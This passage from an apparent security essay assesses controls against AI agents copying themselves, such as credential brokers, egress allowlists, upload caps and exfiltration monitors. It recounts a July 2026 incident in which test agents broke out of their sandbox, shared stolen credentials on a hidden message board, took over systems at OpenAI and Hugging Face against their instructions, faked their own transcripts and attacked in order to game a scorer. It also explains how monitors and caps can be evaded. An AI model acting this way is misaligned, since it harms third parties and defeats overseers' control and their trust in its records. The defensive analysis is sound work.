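Neither Claude nor its harness sees the credential. In an earlier design, Anthropic ran Claude's code in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker could steal tokens just by planting text that persuaded Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work, presumably on machines supplied by the hosted service. That is very close to harness copying. Anthropic considered narrower tokens but did not want to rely on them, because that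 would mean assuming Claude cannot do much with limited access, which may stop being true as models improve.

The two methods differ most when a copy leaves the sandbox. If the operator has given the agent a token, the copy can keep using it until it expires. With a broker, the copy has no token to take, and it loses access as long as the broker accepts calls only from the original session. A copy that stays inside the sandbox can probably use the broker as freely as its parent. But every request goes through the broker, so it can refuse some of them, and the operator can cut off access immediately instead of waiting for a token to expire. A token is simpler to run and seems reasonable for something as limited as pushing to one branch.

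A broker prevents an agent from stealing a key, but if the broker's policy lets the agent start servers, the agent can still start one without seeing the key. *Under the hood* (2026) describes an additional control in Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for running agents in build jobs. While the agent runs, it can read from GitHub but can only queue its changes. After it exits, ordinary software removes secrets and unwanted content from the queue and limits the type and number of changes, for example to three pull requests per run. If each pull request starts one build job, the agent can start at most three jobs that way.

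Brokers also concentrate risk. Agentic Workflows keeps the model key in one container and tool credentials behind another. GitHub lists both containers, along with the firewall, as privileged components that the design has to trust. Infisical, which makes secrets-management software, offers a broker that runs on the developer's computer. It gives the agent placeholders and swaps in the real secrets as requests leave. The broker runs under the developer's login, and only an operating-system sandbox separates it from the agent, so an agent that escaped the sandbox could probably reach every secret the developer can.

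### Which credentials matter most

The most dangerous credentials are those that supply several of a copy's needs at once or that outlast attempts to remove them. For a typical company's coding agent, a reasonable ranking is:

| Rank | What the credential can do | What a copy gains | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create further credentials | Access that can outlive the original credential | Keep it away from agents entirely |
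| 2 | Start cloud machines | A machine, usually with a network connection | Quota on machines as well as a spending limit |
| 3 | Change build pipelines | A machine, stored secrets and scheduled restarts | Human review of every change |
| 4 | Pay for model use | A hosted model for a harness copy | Broker with a daily cap |
| 5 | Read stored weights | A model to copy | Storage the agent cannot reach |

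The ability to create credentials is the first permission to restrict, because an agent can use it to get around the limits on its other permissions. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent used an administrator token for an internal package service to create a lasting user account there. Revoking the token would not have been enough to end the agent's access, because the account would have remained.

Weights come last only because anyone can download a good open model. At a company that develops frontier models, a credential for unreleased weights would belong near the top. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evaluation group's Frontier Risk Report, which concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission. The Frontier Risk Report also concluded that the agents could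 not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation.

### What each credential could pay for

Suppose an agent has a standing cloud key with a spending limit of $1,000 a month. A harness copy costs $1 an hour, including a small server and its model use, and a weight copy costs $5 an hour because it needs a server with two data-centre GPUs. The total running time of all copies in a month cannot exceed the limit divided by the hourly price.

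| | Harness copies at $1 an hour | Weight copies at $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Total running time per month | 1,000 hours | 200 hours |
| How long one copy could run | The whole month | 8 days |
| Copies that could run for one day | 41 | 8 |
| Copies that could run for one hour | 1,000 | 200 |

One harness copy would cost $720 in a 30-day month, so this limit would never stop it. The allowance resets each month, and the copy could run until somebody questioned the bill.

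A spending limit may also take effect late if the provider's billing data lags behind actual use. If an agent started 200 GPU servers, reached the limit after one hour, and wasn't stopped until eight hours later, the servers would cost $9,000. With a quota of two machines, the same delay would cost at most $80 more than the limit. The quota restricts how fast an agent can spend, which matters more here than the monthly total.

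An agent can't use a one-hour GitHub token for one repository to rent a server, but it can still start copies of itself if pushing code triggers build jobs. Suppose the build service accepts 20 jobs at a time from the repository and stops each after six hours. The agent could start 20 copies with a combined running time of 120 hours. The last could still be running almost seven hours after GitHub issued the token, because expiry ends access to the repository but doesn't stop jobs that are already running. If the token also let the agent add a scheduled job, new copies could start every day.

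The number falls to zero if the token excludes changes to build definitions and a person has to approve each build of the agent's code. Even without those controls, a copy of the harness running in a build job would need a key for a hosted model. The repository token is therefore much safer than the cloud key, mainly because it permits fewer actions. An hour is still long enough for the complete replications that Air and colleagues timed.

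### A worm that spread through developers' tokens

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud, which was ordinary malware and not an AI agent, showed how far a program can spread using valid credentials. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that the worm compromised more than 500 packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. The worm searched infected environments for credentials, including GitHub tokens and cloud keys. It then logged in to npm as the developer whose credentials it had stolen and published infected versions of other packages, which could infect anyone who installed them.

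Once the worm had a developer's credentials, it could spread without exploiting a software flaw, because npm accepted what looked like a normal update. A coding agent that could read those credentials could use the same route.

GitHub, which runs npm, removed the infected packages and blocked uploads that contained known signs of the malware. This worked against a worm with recognisable code, but would probably work less well against an agent that rewrote its code for each copy. In GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), the company also announced that it would restrict publishing to three methods:

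- publishing from a developer's own machine with a second login factor
- tokens that expire after seven days
- trusted publishing, in which a build system proves its identity to the registry instead of storing a token

The seven-day limit reduces the supply of old tokens but does little against a worm that uses a token as soon as it finds one. A second login factor is stronger because a worm can't get it by stealing a token.

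### Build systems that lend their authority

Trusted publishing removes the stored token but leaves the build system with permission to publish. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) describes a May 2026 attack on TanStack, an open-source JavaScript project. The attackers published 84 malicious package versions in six minutes without stealing an npm token. They got their code into the project's release process, which could request short-lived publishing tokens, and used those tokens to publish. The release process was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Shortening the tokens' lifetime to ten minutes would not have prevented the attack.

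Outside researchers noticed the packages within about 20 minutes. TanStack acknowledged that the attack might have gone undetected for much longer if the malware had not accidentally broken some tests. The project has since removed the unsafe build settings and tightened its publishing controls.

Since May 2026, GitHub has also let npm maintainers require a person to approve new versions with a second login factor before publication. With this setting on, a compromised build job cannot publish alone. This is the right separation, but it is optional. In June, GitHub stopped less trusted jobs from altering stored files that release jobs later reuse, which closed one of the routes the TanStack attackers used.

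The same weakness could let a coding agent's pull request start copies of the agent, so the build job needs its own narrow permissions.

### Secrets in files and on the internet

Many credentials are easy to find. NVIDIA warns that developers' machines commonly hold keys in configuration files and environment variables, and that sandboxed programs often inherit keys their task does not require. Christodorescu and colleagues include secret leaks from Devin, a commercial coding agent, among 11 case studies of attacks on agents, and classify the leaks partly as violations of least privilege. Issuing a narrowly scoped token does little to restrict an agent that can also read an older, broader key.

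Leaked credentials often keep working for years. GitGuardian (2026) retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64 percent still worked in January 2026. It also counted 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34 percent more than in 2024. GitGuardian sells tools for detecting secrets, so it has a reason to emphasise the problem, but an agent could find plenty of secrets even if the true number were much smaller. The Hacker News reports that in October 2026 attackers compromised about 1,900 GitHub users' accounts and tried to extract 3,174 secrets from build systems.

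Scoping an agent's own credentials does not limit those it finds elsewhere. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could make changes, and shared the credentials with other agents. OpenAI had not issued these credentials, so it could not have limited their permissions or set them to expire. A broker could have helped if it had handled all the agent's traffic and removed any credentials the agent added. GitHub now lets people revoke exposed GitHub tokens they find anywhere, but someone has to find each token before an agent does.

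### When the issuer is wrong

All of these limits work only if the service that issues credentials applies them correctly. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained an administrator token through a flaw in the package service's system for renewing tokens. An agent started with an ordinary credential that many workloads shared and got the service to issue a valid token with administrator rights, which the service accepted because it had signed the token itself. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to the service's developer, JFrog.

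Reducing the original credential's permissions might not have prevented this, because the flaw allowed an agent to exceed them. Keeping agents from reaching the issuer at all is more reliable. A broker can renew tokens for them, so the operator can block the agents' network path to the renewal system.

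## Limits on outbound network traffic

Egress control restricts the traffic that can leave an environment. An agent that starts a copy on another machine has to send something out, even if it is only a request to rent a server, so egress control could in principle stop an agent from starting any copy outside its sandbox. NVIDIA lists it as one of three mandatory controls for coding agents, along with blocking changes to configuration files and to anything outside the project folder. But a useful agent needs some network connections, and it can often misuse them.

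### Forms of egress control

Operators can cut off network access, allow traffic only to listed destinations, inspect traffic, supply packages from an internal server, or limit how much data is sent. Many operators combine several of these measures.

| Form | What it checks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Nothing, because every connection fails | Work that leaves later, such as a commit |
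| Allowlist by address | The numerical address and port of the destination | Which site at that address gets the data, and what the data is |
| Allowlist by name | The destination's name | Which account at that site gets the data, and what the data is |
| Inspecting proxy | The whole request | Disguised data; traffic that does not pass through the proxy |
| Internal package mirror | Which packages the agent requests | What a package does once it runs |
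| Volume cap | The number of bytes sent | Where they go and what they mean |

A sandbox with no network access is the easiest to verify, since any connection that succeeds is a fault. Text that the agent writes still reaches other machines, because the harness sends the output of each command to the model service and somebody eventually merges the agent's work.

Allowlists by name depend on translating each name into an address. Sandlock looks up every permitted name once, when the sandbox starts, and then allows connections only to the addresses it found, so the owner of a permitted name can't redirect traffic to a different machine during the session. Sandlock doesn't accept wildcards, such as every name ending in a company's domain, because they have no definite address to check. Wang and Zheng found that the checks add about 35 microseconds to each exchange, while a call to a model takes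 at least a tenth of a second.

An inspecting proxy reads the agent's requests and forwards the acceptable ones. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy can read it only if the programs in the sandbox trust a certificate that the operator has issued. Sandlock makes this certificate optional. Without it, Sandlock can check where an encrypted connection goes but not what the agent requests.

A package mirror is a server inside the organisation that holds copies of public software packages. Agents can install what they need from it without contacting the public registry, and the operator can remove a package that turns out to be malicious. But the mirror still needs an internet connection unless people copy packages onto it by hand.

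For destinations not on any list, NVIDIA recommends asking a person for approval every time, even if the destination was approved before. It also recommends company-wide prohibitions that individual developers can't override. An approval request usually shows where the data is going, but the person reviewing it may have no practical way to judge what the data contains.

### Why an address allowlist is not enough

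Wang and Zheng call allowlists of addresses and ports "necessary but not sufficient". An allowlist stops an agent from connecting to arbitrary machines on the internet, but the agent can still misuse a permitted address, because a single address can serve many purposes. In their example, an agent that legitimately calls OpenAI's model service could also reach an attacker's endpoint through the same address.

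Filtering by domain name has a similar weakness. A code-hosting site typically uses one domain name for all its customers, so a firewall that lets an agent push code to its owner's repository also lets it push to a stranger's, if the agent has a credential for the stranger's account. The agent could easily copy out a hundred-line harness this way.

Wang and Zheng therefore recommend rules that filter web requests by method (roughly, whether the request reads or writes), site and path within the site. An operator could allow an agent to download packages from PyPI but not to publish them, which would have blocked the upload that Mythos 5 made during Anthropic's tests. Download requests still carry a little data out, because the agent chooses the path. A credential broker can more directly prevent pushes to strangers' repositories. It replaces the agent's credentials with the operator's own,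 so the site accepts pushes only where the operator has permission to write.

Operators can also split a task into stages with separate permissions. With Sandlock, for example, one stage can read private files without a network connection, while another has the connection but can't open the files. The stages still pass data through a pipe, and Sandlock does not check that data, so if the first stage puts a secret in its output, the second can send it over the network.

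### What a volume cap delays

A volume cap works without any judgement about destinations or content. If a file has size *S* and the cap is *C* per day, sending the file takes at least *S*/*C* days. A cap of 1 GB a day would therefore delay a copy of Qwen3.5-122B's 119 GB of weights by 119 days. Other items take much less time, or much more:

| What the agent sends | Size | Time at 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
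| Weights of a 5-trillion-parameter model | 5,000 GB | Nearly 14 years |
| Weights of Qwen3.5-122B | 119 GB | 119 days |
| Weights of a compressed 8-billion-parameter model | 4 GB | 4 days |
| A harness and prompt | 1 MB | 86 seconds |
| A request to download an open model | A few kilobytes | Under a second |

These times assume that the cap is a steady limit of about 12 kilobytes a second. If it is a daily total instead, the agent can send its first gigabyte at full speed, including the harness, which would take almost no time. Either way, a 1 MB harness uses a thousandth of one day's allowance.

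An agent can avoid most of the delay from a cap on outgoing traffic by downloading an open model onto another machine, because the cap doesn't count incoming weights. Air and colleagues saw this choice most often with Claude Opus 4.6. If the new machine is outside the boundary, the agent sends only the instruction to download. If it is inside, the download also sends back small acknowledgement packets. If the cap counts these packets, a 119 GB download might use about 2 GB of the allowance, causing a delay of two days instead of 119. Leaving model-hosting sites off the allowlist would be a better defence, though it would inconvenience developers who work with open models.

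The cap on outbound data also has to apply to all sandboxes combined. If each of 119 sandboxes can send 1 GB a day, agents that divide a 119 GB file of model weights among them can send all of it in one day. Compression also shortens the delay. Under a combined cap of 1 GB a day, shrinking the weights sixteenfold would cut the transfer from 119 days to about a week.

A cap on the volume of outbound traffic mainly hinders an agent that has to send a large set of weights across the network boundary because the weights aren't available elsewhere. It barely affects an agent that copies only its harness, has the new machine download an open model, or spreads instructions as text. It has no effect on a copy that runs inside the boundary. For an ordinary coding agent, an allowlist of permitted destinations matters far more than a cap.

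### How developers protect their own weights

A cap on outbound traffic is more useful to a company with an unreleased model, because nobody can download the weights elsewhere. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a February 2024 proposal by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, relies on model weights being much larger than most secrets. If a company's servers can't send out as much data over a model's lifetime as the weights contain, an attacker who has taken over every server still can't get the weights out through the network.

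Greenblatt estimated a 25 percent chance that limiting and compressing uploads could cheaply stop anyone who did not also defeat the data centre's physical security, and about a 60 percent chance that it would at least be a useful line of defence. Greenblatt disclaims security expertise, and these are rough guesses that depend mostly on how much text a model sends to its users compared with the model's size.

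Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put preliminary limits on outbound traffic from the secure environments that hold its model weights. They were among more than 100 new security controls, and Anthropic described them as more experimental than the rest. The aim is to make the limits low enough that even an attacker who had compromised other systems would have great difficulty removing the weights before being noticed, but Anthropic had not yet achieved this. It reported that setting limits had already improved its ability to detect attacks, because it had to work out how data was leaving its systems. It added that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

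The main obstacle is that a company cannot set the cap below the traffic its customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell et al., 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day, and that a frontier model's weights are about the same size. A cap that allowed this much text through would delay theft by only about a day. This is a worst case, because an attacker using the whole allowance would leave none for customers, and the company would presumably notice the failed requests. The estimate still counts against the more hopeful version of Greenblatt's proposal, because a model in use for a year would send out hundreds of times the size of its weights.

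Compressing replies before they cross the boundary allows a lower cap on outbound traffic, so copying the model's weights out would take longer. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues used language models to shrink real chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their size, which would extend the copying time from one day to ten. Asking the model to rewrite its answers more briefly would extend it to about 20 days on mathematics and coding problems. In a more radical scheme, a small model outside the boundary drafts an answer and receives only ten yes-or-no corrections from the large one. This would extend the time to about 250 days if it worked every time, but on the harder problem sets it fixed only 7 to 38 percent of the small model's wrong answers.

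A company that adds private weights to a public model gains less from limits on outbound traffic, because those weights may be only 100 MB. At a limit of 1 GB a day, copying them out would take 2.4 hours.

### Checking replies for hidden data

A thief might also hide pieces of the weights in normal-looking replies, which the cap has to allow. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024) proposes running a small language model over outgoing text to flag anything improbable. This takes little compute and would catch crude attempts, but a thief can hide data in text that reads like ordinary prose.

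In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) aimed to limit how much stolen weight data a model's replies could carry. A separate trusted server repeats a random sample of the model's work and compares the results. For one 30-billion-parameter model, they estimate that this would make undetected theft more than 200 times slower. With that slowdown, stealing a 1 TB model would take over 200 days instead of about one. The result depends on an uncompromised checking server, reliable logs, and a sample that the attacker can't predict. It also assumes that no data leaves by another route, such as the timing of messages.

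In a follow-up study, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the 2025 method with a simple rule that raised an alarm at the first reply containing a word fragment it classed as dangerous. The rule missed one type of simulated attack completely and raised an alarm in nearly every stream of honest traffic. The study's new monitor, which combines evidence from many replies, raised no false alarms in the tests and caught the attack that the rule had missed, typically within 6 to 14 replies. Its design keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 percent, provided that honest traffic stays like the traffic used to set it up. The comparison is a little unfair to the 2025 method, because the 2025 paper had left open how to combine evidence from many replies.

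A better-informed attacker did much better. On two of the four models, the monitor almost never caught this attacker within 250 replies, even at the fastest rates in the test. On one of these models, the attacker was hiding about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model would take about 17 months if a company sent out 1 TB of text a day and the attacker stayed undetected. A 256-bit secret key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or roughly 30 replies, so the monitor's protection, like that of a volume cap, depends on the size of what the attacker wants.

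Limits on uploads also don't stop an agent from copying itself within an AI company's network. Redwood Research points out that an attacker who controls the servers could run the model there without supervision instead of stealing it. An agent inside the company could do the same, and its weights would never leave the network. Preventing that requires controls on who can start jobs on the company's machines.

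### Traffic that operators overlook

A program has to look up a site's address before it can contact the site by name. A lookup for an unfamiliar name normally goes to a server run by that name's owner, so the name itself can carry a small amount of data out even if the firewall then refuses the connection. NVIDIA recommends restricting lookups to designated, trusted servers. This helps most if those servers refuse names that aren't on the allowlist, since a server that forwards every lookup would forward the data too.

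Firewall rules may also cover only the most common kind of traffic. The Linux feature behind Sandlock's simplest network rules controls TCP, which carries most web traffic, but not UDP or ICMP, which other services and diagnostic tools use. Sandlock's supervisor handles those two separately. An operator who wrote rules only for TCP might not realize that UDP and ICMP traffic could still leave the sandbox.

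Some of an agent's tools may run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA warns that this is often true of hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at certain moments, and of the programs that supply extra tools. A project's configuration files can define both, so an agent that can edit those files may be able to get a program started where the egress rules don't apply. This is one reason NVIDIA considers protecting the files mandatory. It advises that only a person should change them, by hand, and that the harness should not offer the option to approve an agent's edit.

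Misconfiguration can defeat any of these controls. Anthropic's supposedly offline test machines, for example, turned out to have internet access. A simple precaution is to attempt a forbidden connection from inside the sandbox before each run and cancel the run if the connection succeeds. This would have exposed Anthropic's mistake before the models started work. Wang and Zheng included such a check among ten tests of Sandlock, all of which gave the expected result. An operator can use the check to confirm that a rule works, but not that it is the right rule.

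### Paths through permitted services

An allowlist may also leave a transitive path to the internet. If a sandbox can contact a service that can contact the internet, the agent may be able to reach the internet through that service even though no rule allows it. The sandbox's firewall records this only as permitted traffic to the service.

A package mirror that fetches new packages on request could give an agent a way out of its sandbox, because the mirror accepts requests from many sandboxes and has its own internet connection. OpenAI's agents got out through a shared package service in July 2026. A build server that runs an agent's code can provide a similar path, as can a hosted model service that runs web searches at a model's request.

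Operators can look for indirect paths from the sandbox to the internet by listing which services each service can contact, then following every chain that starts at the sandbox. The list soon goes out of date if teams keep adding connections, so removing a path is safer than monitoring it. For example, a separate job could download approved packages on a schedule and copy them to the package mirror that agents use. The mirror would then need no internet connection, but developers would have to wait for packages that had not yet been approved.

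## The July 2026 OpenAI incident, control by control

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. They were trying to raise their test score, not copy themselves. The incident is nevertheless the best public test of infrastructure controls, because OpenAI had many controls in place at once and strong agents worked hard to get past them.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can build a working attack on a given software flaw. An agent proves success by retrieving a flag. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues found a somewhat different motive. The agents had already worked out how to derive the flags, but they believed an automated scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked.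 OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

OpenAI's technical report does not describe any agent copying model weights, and mentions weights only when it says that OpenAI secured its own during the clean-up. Wijk and colleagues looked at the assignments one leading coordinator gave to other agents and sorted them into six kinds of work, none of which was copying weights. The closest thing to a copy was a small remote-control program that agents installed on Hugging Face's machines. It fetched commands and returned results, but the models choosing the commands were still running at OpenAI.

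The agents obtained most of what a lasting copy needs: other people's machines, credentials, a route to the internet and ways to keep their access. The missing item was a model to run, which they could easily have found on Hugging Face itself.

### From the first note to disclosure

The trouble began two months before the break-in, during training.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with a blocked task tries to reach the internet through OpenAI's package service and fails |
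| 12 May | An agent leaves a note in the service asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the service |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads responders to the agents, but the test continues |
| 4–6 July | The agents' traffic brings the service down; OpenAI finds the takeover and rebuilds the service |
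| 7 July | Cybersecurity testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents take over parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by unidentified AI agents |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies realise that they are investigating the same incident |
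| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

### Refusals and classifiers

The models' training failed to keep them from attacking systems outside the task. Each agent had instructions to use only the intended flaw, but agents joined the attack knowing that it was out of scope. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers, though here it lacked its usual system prompt and safeguards.

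The agents showed some restraint about causing damage, but much less about gaining access. Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agents ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

OpenAI had switched off its classifiers to measure what the models could do, so the incident did not test the classifiers. OpenAI says they would have flagged the agents' responses in ExploitGym. But every ExploitGym task requires an attack, so a classifier could flag the whole test without being able to distinguish an assigned attack from an attack on a third party.

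OpenAI's auto-review mode, in which a second model checks tool calls that need extra permissions, is closer to what was missing. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI examined. But OpenAI tested it on recordings, so the agents had no chance to look for a way around it.

### Separation between runs

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel and meant each to work alone. This failed because the package service they shared did not isolate its users, so an agent with only permission to install packages could leave notes for others to read. OpenAI erased the notes when it rebuilt the service on 6 July, but agents soon found another way to leave them. In the first three hours of the new main message board, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages.

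Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents that communicated on this board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. They were a small share of the agents OpenAI had launched, but one agent's discovery weakened the boundary for every agent that read about it. For example, the agent that found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July posted them for the rest.

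Suppose each of 1,200 agents has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out. If the agents are isolated, about one escapes on average. If they share what they find, there is a 70 percent chance that all 1,200 can escape, because only one of them has to find a way out.

Sharing also weakened the limit on each agent's work. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible. About ten hours later, it met a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and sent it compressed notes so that the newer agent could take over the research. The newer agent then issued roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. OpenAI had started both agents, so this was not self-copying, but it shows that capping each agent's budget does not limit the total work on a project that agents can hand to one another.

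Agents that started later also used what earlier agents had discovered. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the package service before being stopped, and used them to regain administrator access.

Wijk and colleagues' account of individual agents is less certain than their message counts. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. They found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about.

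### Containers and virtual machines

Each agent ran in a container that was meant to isolate it from the host machine. On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machines running their containers. On 19 July, agents broke out of the package service's own container, took over the server it ran on, and then moved into connected systems. They used a kernel flaw that was already public, so an up-to-date kernel would have stopped that attack.

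Some agents also used their container escape to falsify their own records. They replaced part of the software that carries out tool calls, so the transcript showed one command while another ran. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, always as small tests. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use a different log from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. Either way, an operator can trust a record of an agent's commands only if the operator makes it somewhere the agent cannot reach.

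### The shared credential

In June, agents used a credential to gain administrator access when it should have allowed them only to install software. Many workloads shared the credential, so responders could not revoke it for one agent without cutting off the other workloads.

OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, which partly worked. On 9 July, agents obtained tokens, some valid for a year, from the rebuilt service without any credential, but they could not use them to gain administrator access. They regained that access only on 13 July, through a different flaw.

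### The package service

The package service was meant to supply agents with software without giving them internet access, but they used its connection to reach the internet. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), describes the service as one of the sandbox's main permitted routes to the internet.

OpenAI first tried to repair the service. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt version failed. Early on 8 July, less than two days after that version came online, agents got through. Willison notes that JFrog's release notes later listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI staff. With that many undiscovered flaws, blocking each route as agents found it was unlikely to be enough.

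The service also nearly let agents start their own software on other machines. They stored a container image, the packaged files used to start a container, under the name of a trusted one. If OpenAI's systems had created or restarted a target container for the test, they could have fetched the agents' image and run it automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. For self-copying, this may be the most worrying part of the incident, because if the image had contained a harness, OpenAI's own systems could have started an unsanctioned copy.

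### Outbound rules

OpenAI's network rules blocked direct connections from the test sandboxes to the internet. On 9 July, they stopped even an agent with full control of its virtual machine from connecting directly, presumably because OpenAI enforced them outside that machine. The agent then took an indirect route through the package service, which the rules allowed.

On 12 July, an agent used this path to bring a 731 MB file into OpenAI's environment. A compressed 8-billion-parameter model is about 4 GB, only five or six times as large, so an agent could probably have brought in an open model the same way.

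The rules also varied between workloads. In May, some training runs could reach the web through a centrally controlled cache. Agents in those runs set up a relay on Hugging Face's application-hosting service, using Hugging Face tokens that strangers had exposed online, and searched Google through the relay. Allowing a site that lets users run programs can come close to allowing the whole internet.

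### Missed warnings

OpenAI had at least three warnings before the break-in. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

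The third warning came on 5 July, after the agents' traffic had brought the service down. This time, responders found an unauthorised account and signs of administrator-level control. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but testing resumed two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the agents' communication mattered. The repairs addressed a vulnerable server but not the agents' impossible tasks or their willingness to cheat, and the agents could still reach a rebuilt version of the service.

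The alerts detected the problem, but people decided to carry on. Detection was also slower after the restart, with the next alert coming on 19 July, more than eleven days after agents began reaching the internet. By then, Hugging Face had found the intrusion using a language model to sort its security signals. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

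Even in the final response, more than five hours passed between the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and 17:37, when responders began stopping the tests. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, and took over the server beneath the package service. The next day, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and shut down six groups of containers that agents had started.

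The largest interruption to the attack had come a week earlier, apparently by accident. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably ended them, but do not know why. Activity on the board then fell sharply, which suggests that a deliberate shutdown a few days earlier would have prevented most of the harm.

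### What held at Hugging Face

At Hugging Face, agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator control across several clusters in under 13 hours. Fortune reports that most of their roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed, however.

OpenAI said in its first disclosure that the agents had breached Hugging Face's production database. According to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, Hugging Face later reported in a timeline that the agents had reached an internal database behind the dataset service, but that private network links and an allowlist of addresses had blocked their attempts to connect to the main production database. OpenAI's August report is consistent with this, since the database results it describes come from the dataset service. It also lists production database credentials among the secrets that agents took on 12 July. If those included credentials for the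 main database, the allowlist stopped agents that already had a valid login.

Network protection around Hugging Face's source code failed. Agents stole credentials for the company's VPN, a private network for its staff and systems, and used them to add an outside machine. That machine then had the access of an internal one, and agents downloaded four private repositories. Network rules like this therefore depend on keeping agents away from the credentials that admit new machines.

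Narrow permissions worked where agents encountered them. One agent obtained temporary credentials for a single machine, which let it read information about that machine but not the cluster's wider listings or secrets. SOC Prime describes another stolen credential that had broad administrative rights and gave control of two environments almost immediately.

Hugging Face's build system could run code from a pull request that nobody had merged. On 13 July, agents changed a private repository and opened a draft pull request, which caused the build system to run their code. The code only sent a signal over the network, but an agent could have used the same weakness to start a harness copy.

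Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or published software. It closed the route the agents had used to get in, replaced the affected credentials and tightened the rules on what its clusters will run. The attack had happened mostly over a weekend, so the company also arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day.

### Repairs at OpenAI

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, required microVMs for all workloads in the affected research environment and initially denied them all outbound access. It also cut them off from the package service, which it later removed from that environment altogether. It has since been narrowing outbound access across its research clusters to a short list of approved destinations. These repairs differ in how much they would do against self-copying:

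| Repair | Would it block self-copying? |
|---|---|
| Mandatory microVMs | Not inside the sandbox, but they make it harder for a copy to reach the host |
| No outbound access | Yes, for copies on other machines, as long as the block holds |
| Approved destinations only | Only if agents cannot use any of those destinations to start a program elsewhere |
| Two independent network layers | Not by themselves, but they keep a block in place if one layer fails |
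| Removal of the package service | It closes the route that agents used to reach the internet and each other |
| Faster shutdown | No, but it shortens the life of copies on OpenAI's own machines |

The two network layers, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster, protect against a mistake or a break-in at either one, but not against a service that both allow. A second firewall that permitted the package service would have made no difference on 9 July, so removing the service probably helped more than adding a layer. OpenAI has also added controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries. On 19 July, agents used stolen credentials to create public entry points that may have exposed part of OpenAI's research environment to the internet.

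*AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents. The events of early July partly support this view, because OpenAI restarted the tests despite having good evidence of a takeover. They are weaker evidence against security controls in general, because OpenAI had patched a service that agents could still reach, which is much less demanding than removing every route out.

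To shut agents down faster, OpenAI has expanded its use of monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning action. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. But going by Air and colleagues' timings, an agent could finish copying itself before anyone paused it. OpenAI is still building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

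A shutdown also reaches only the instances the operator knows about. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the research model's family were shut down. Six days later, OpenAI found another version of the model still in use and shut it down.

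## What the limits cost ordinary coding work

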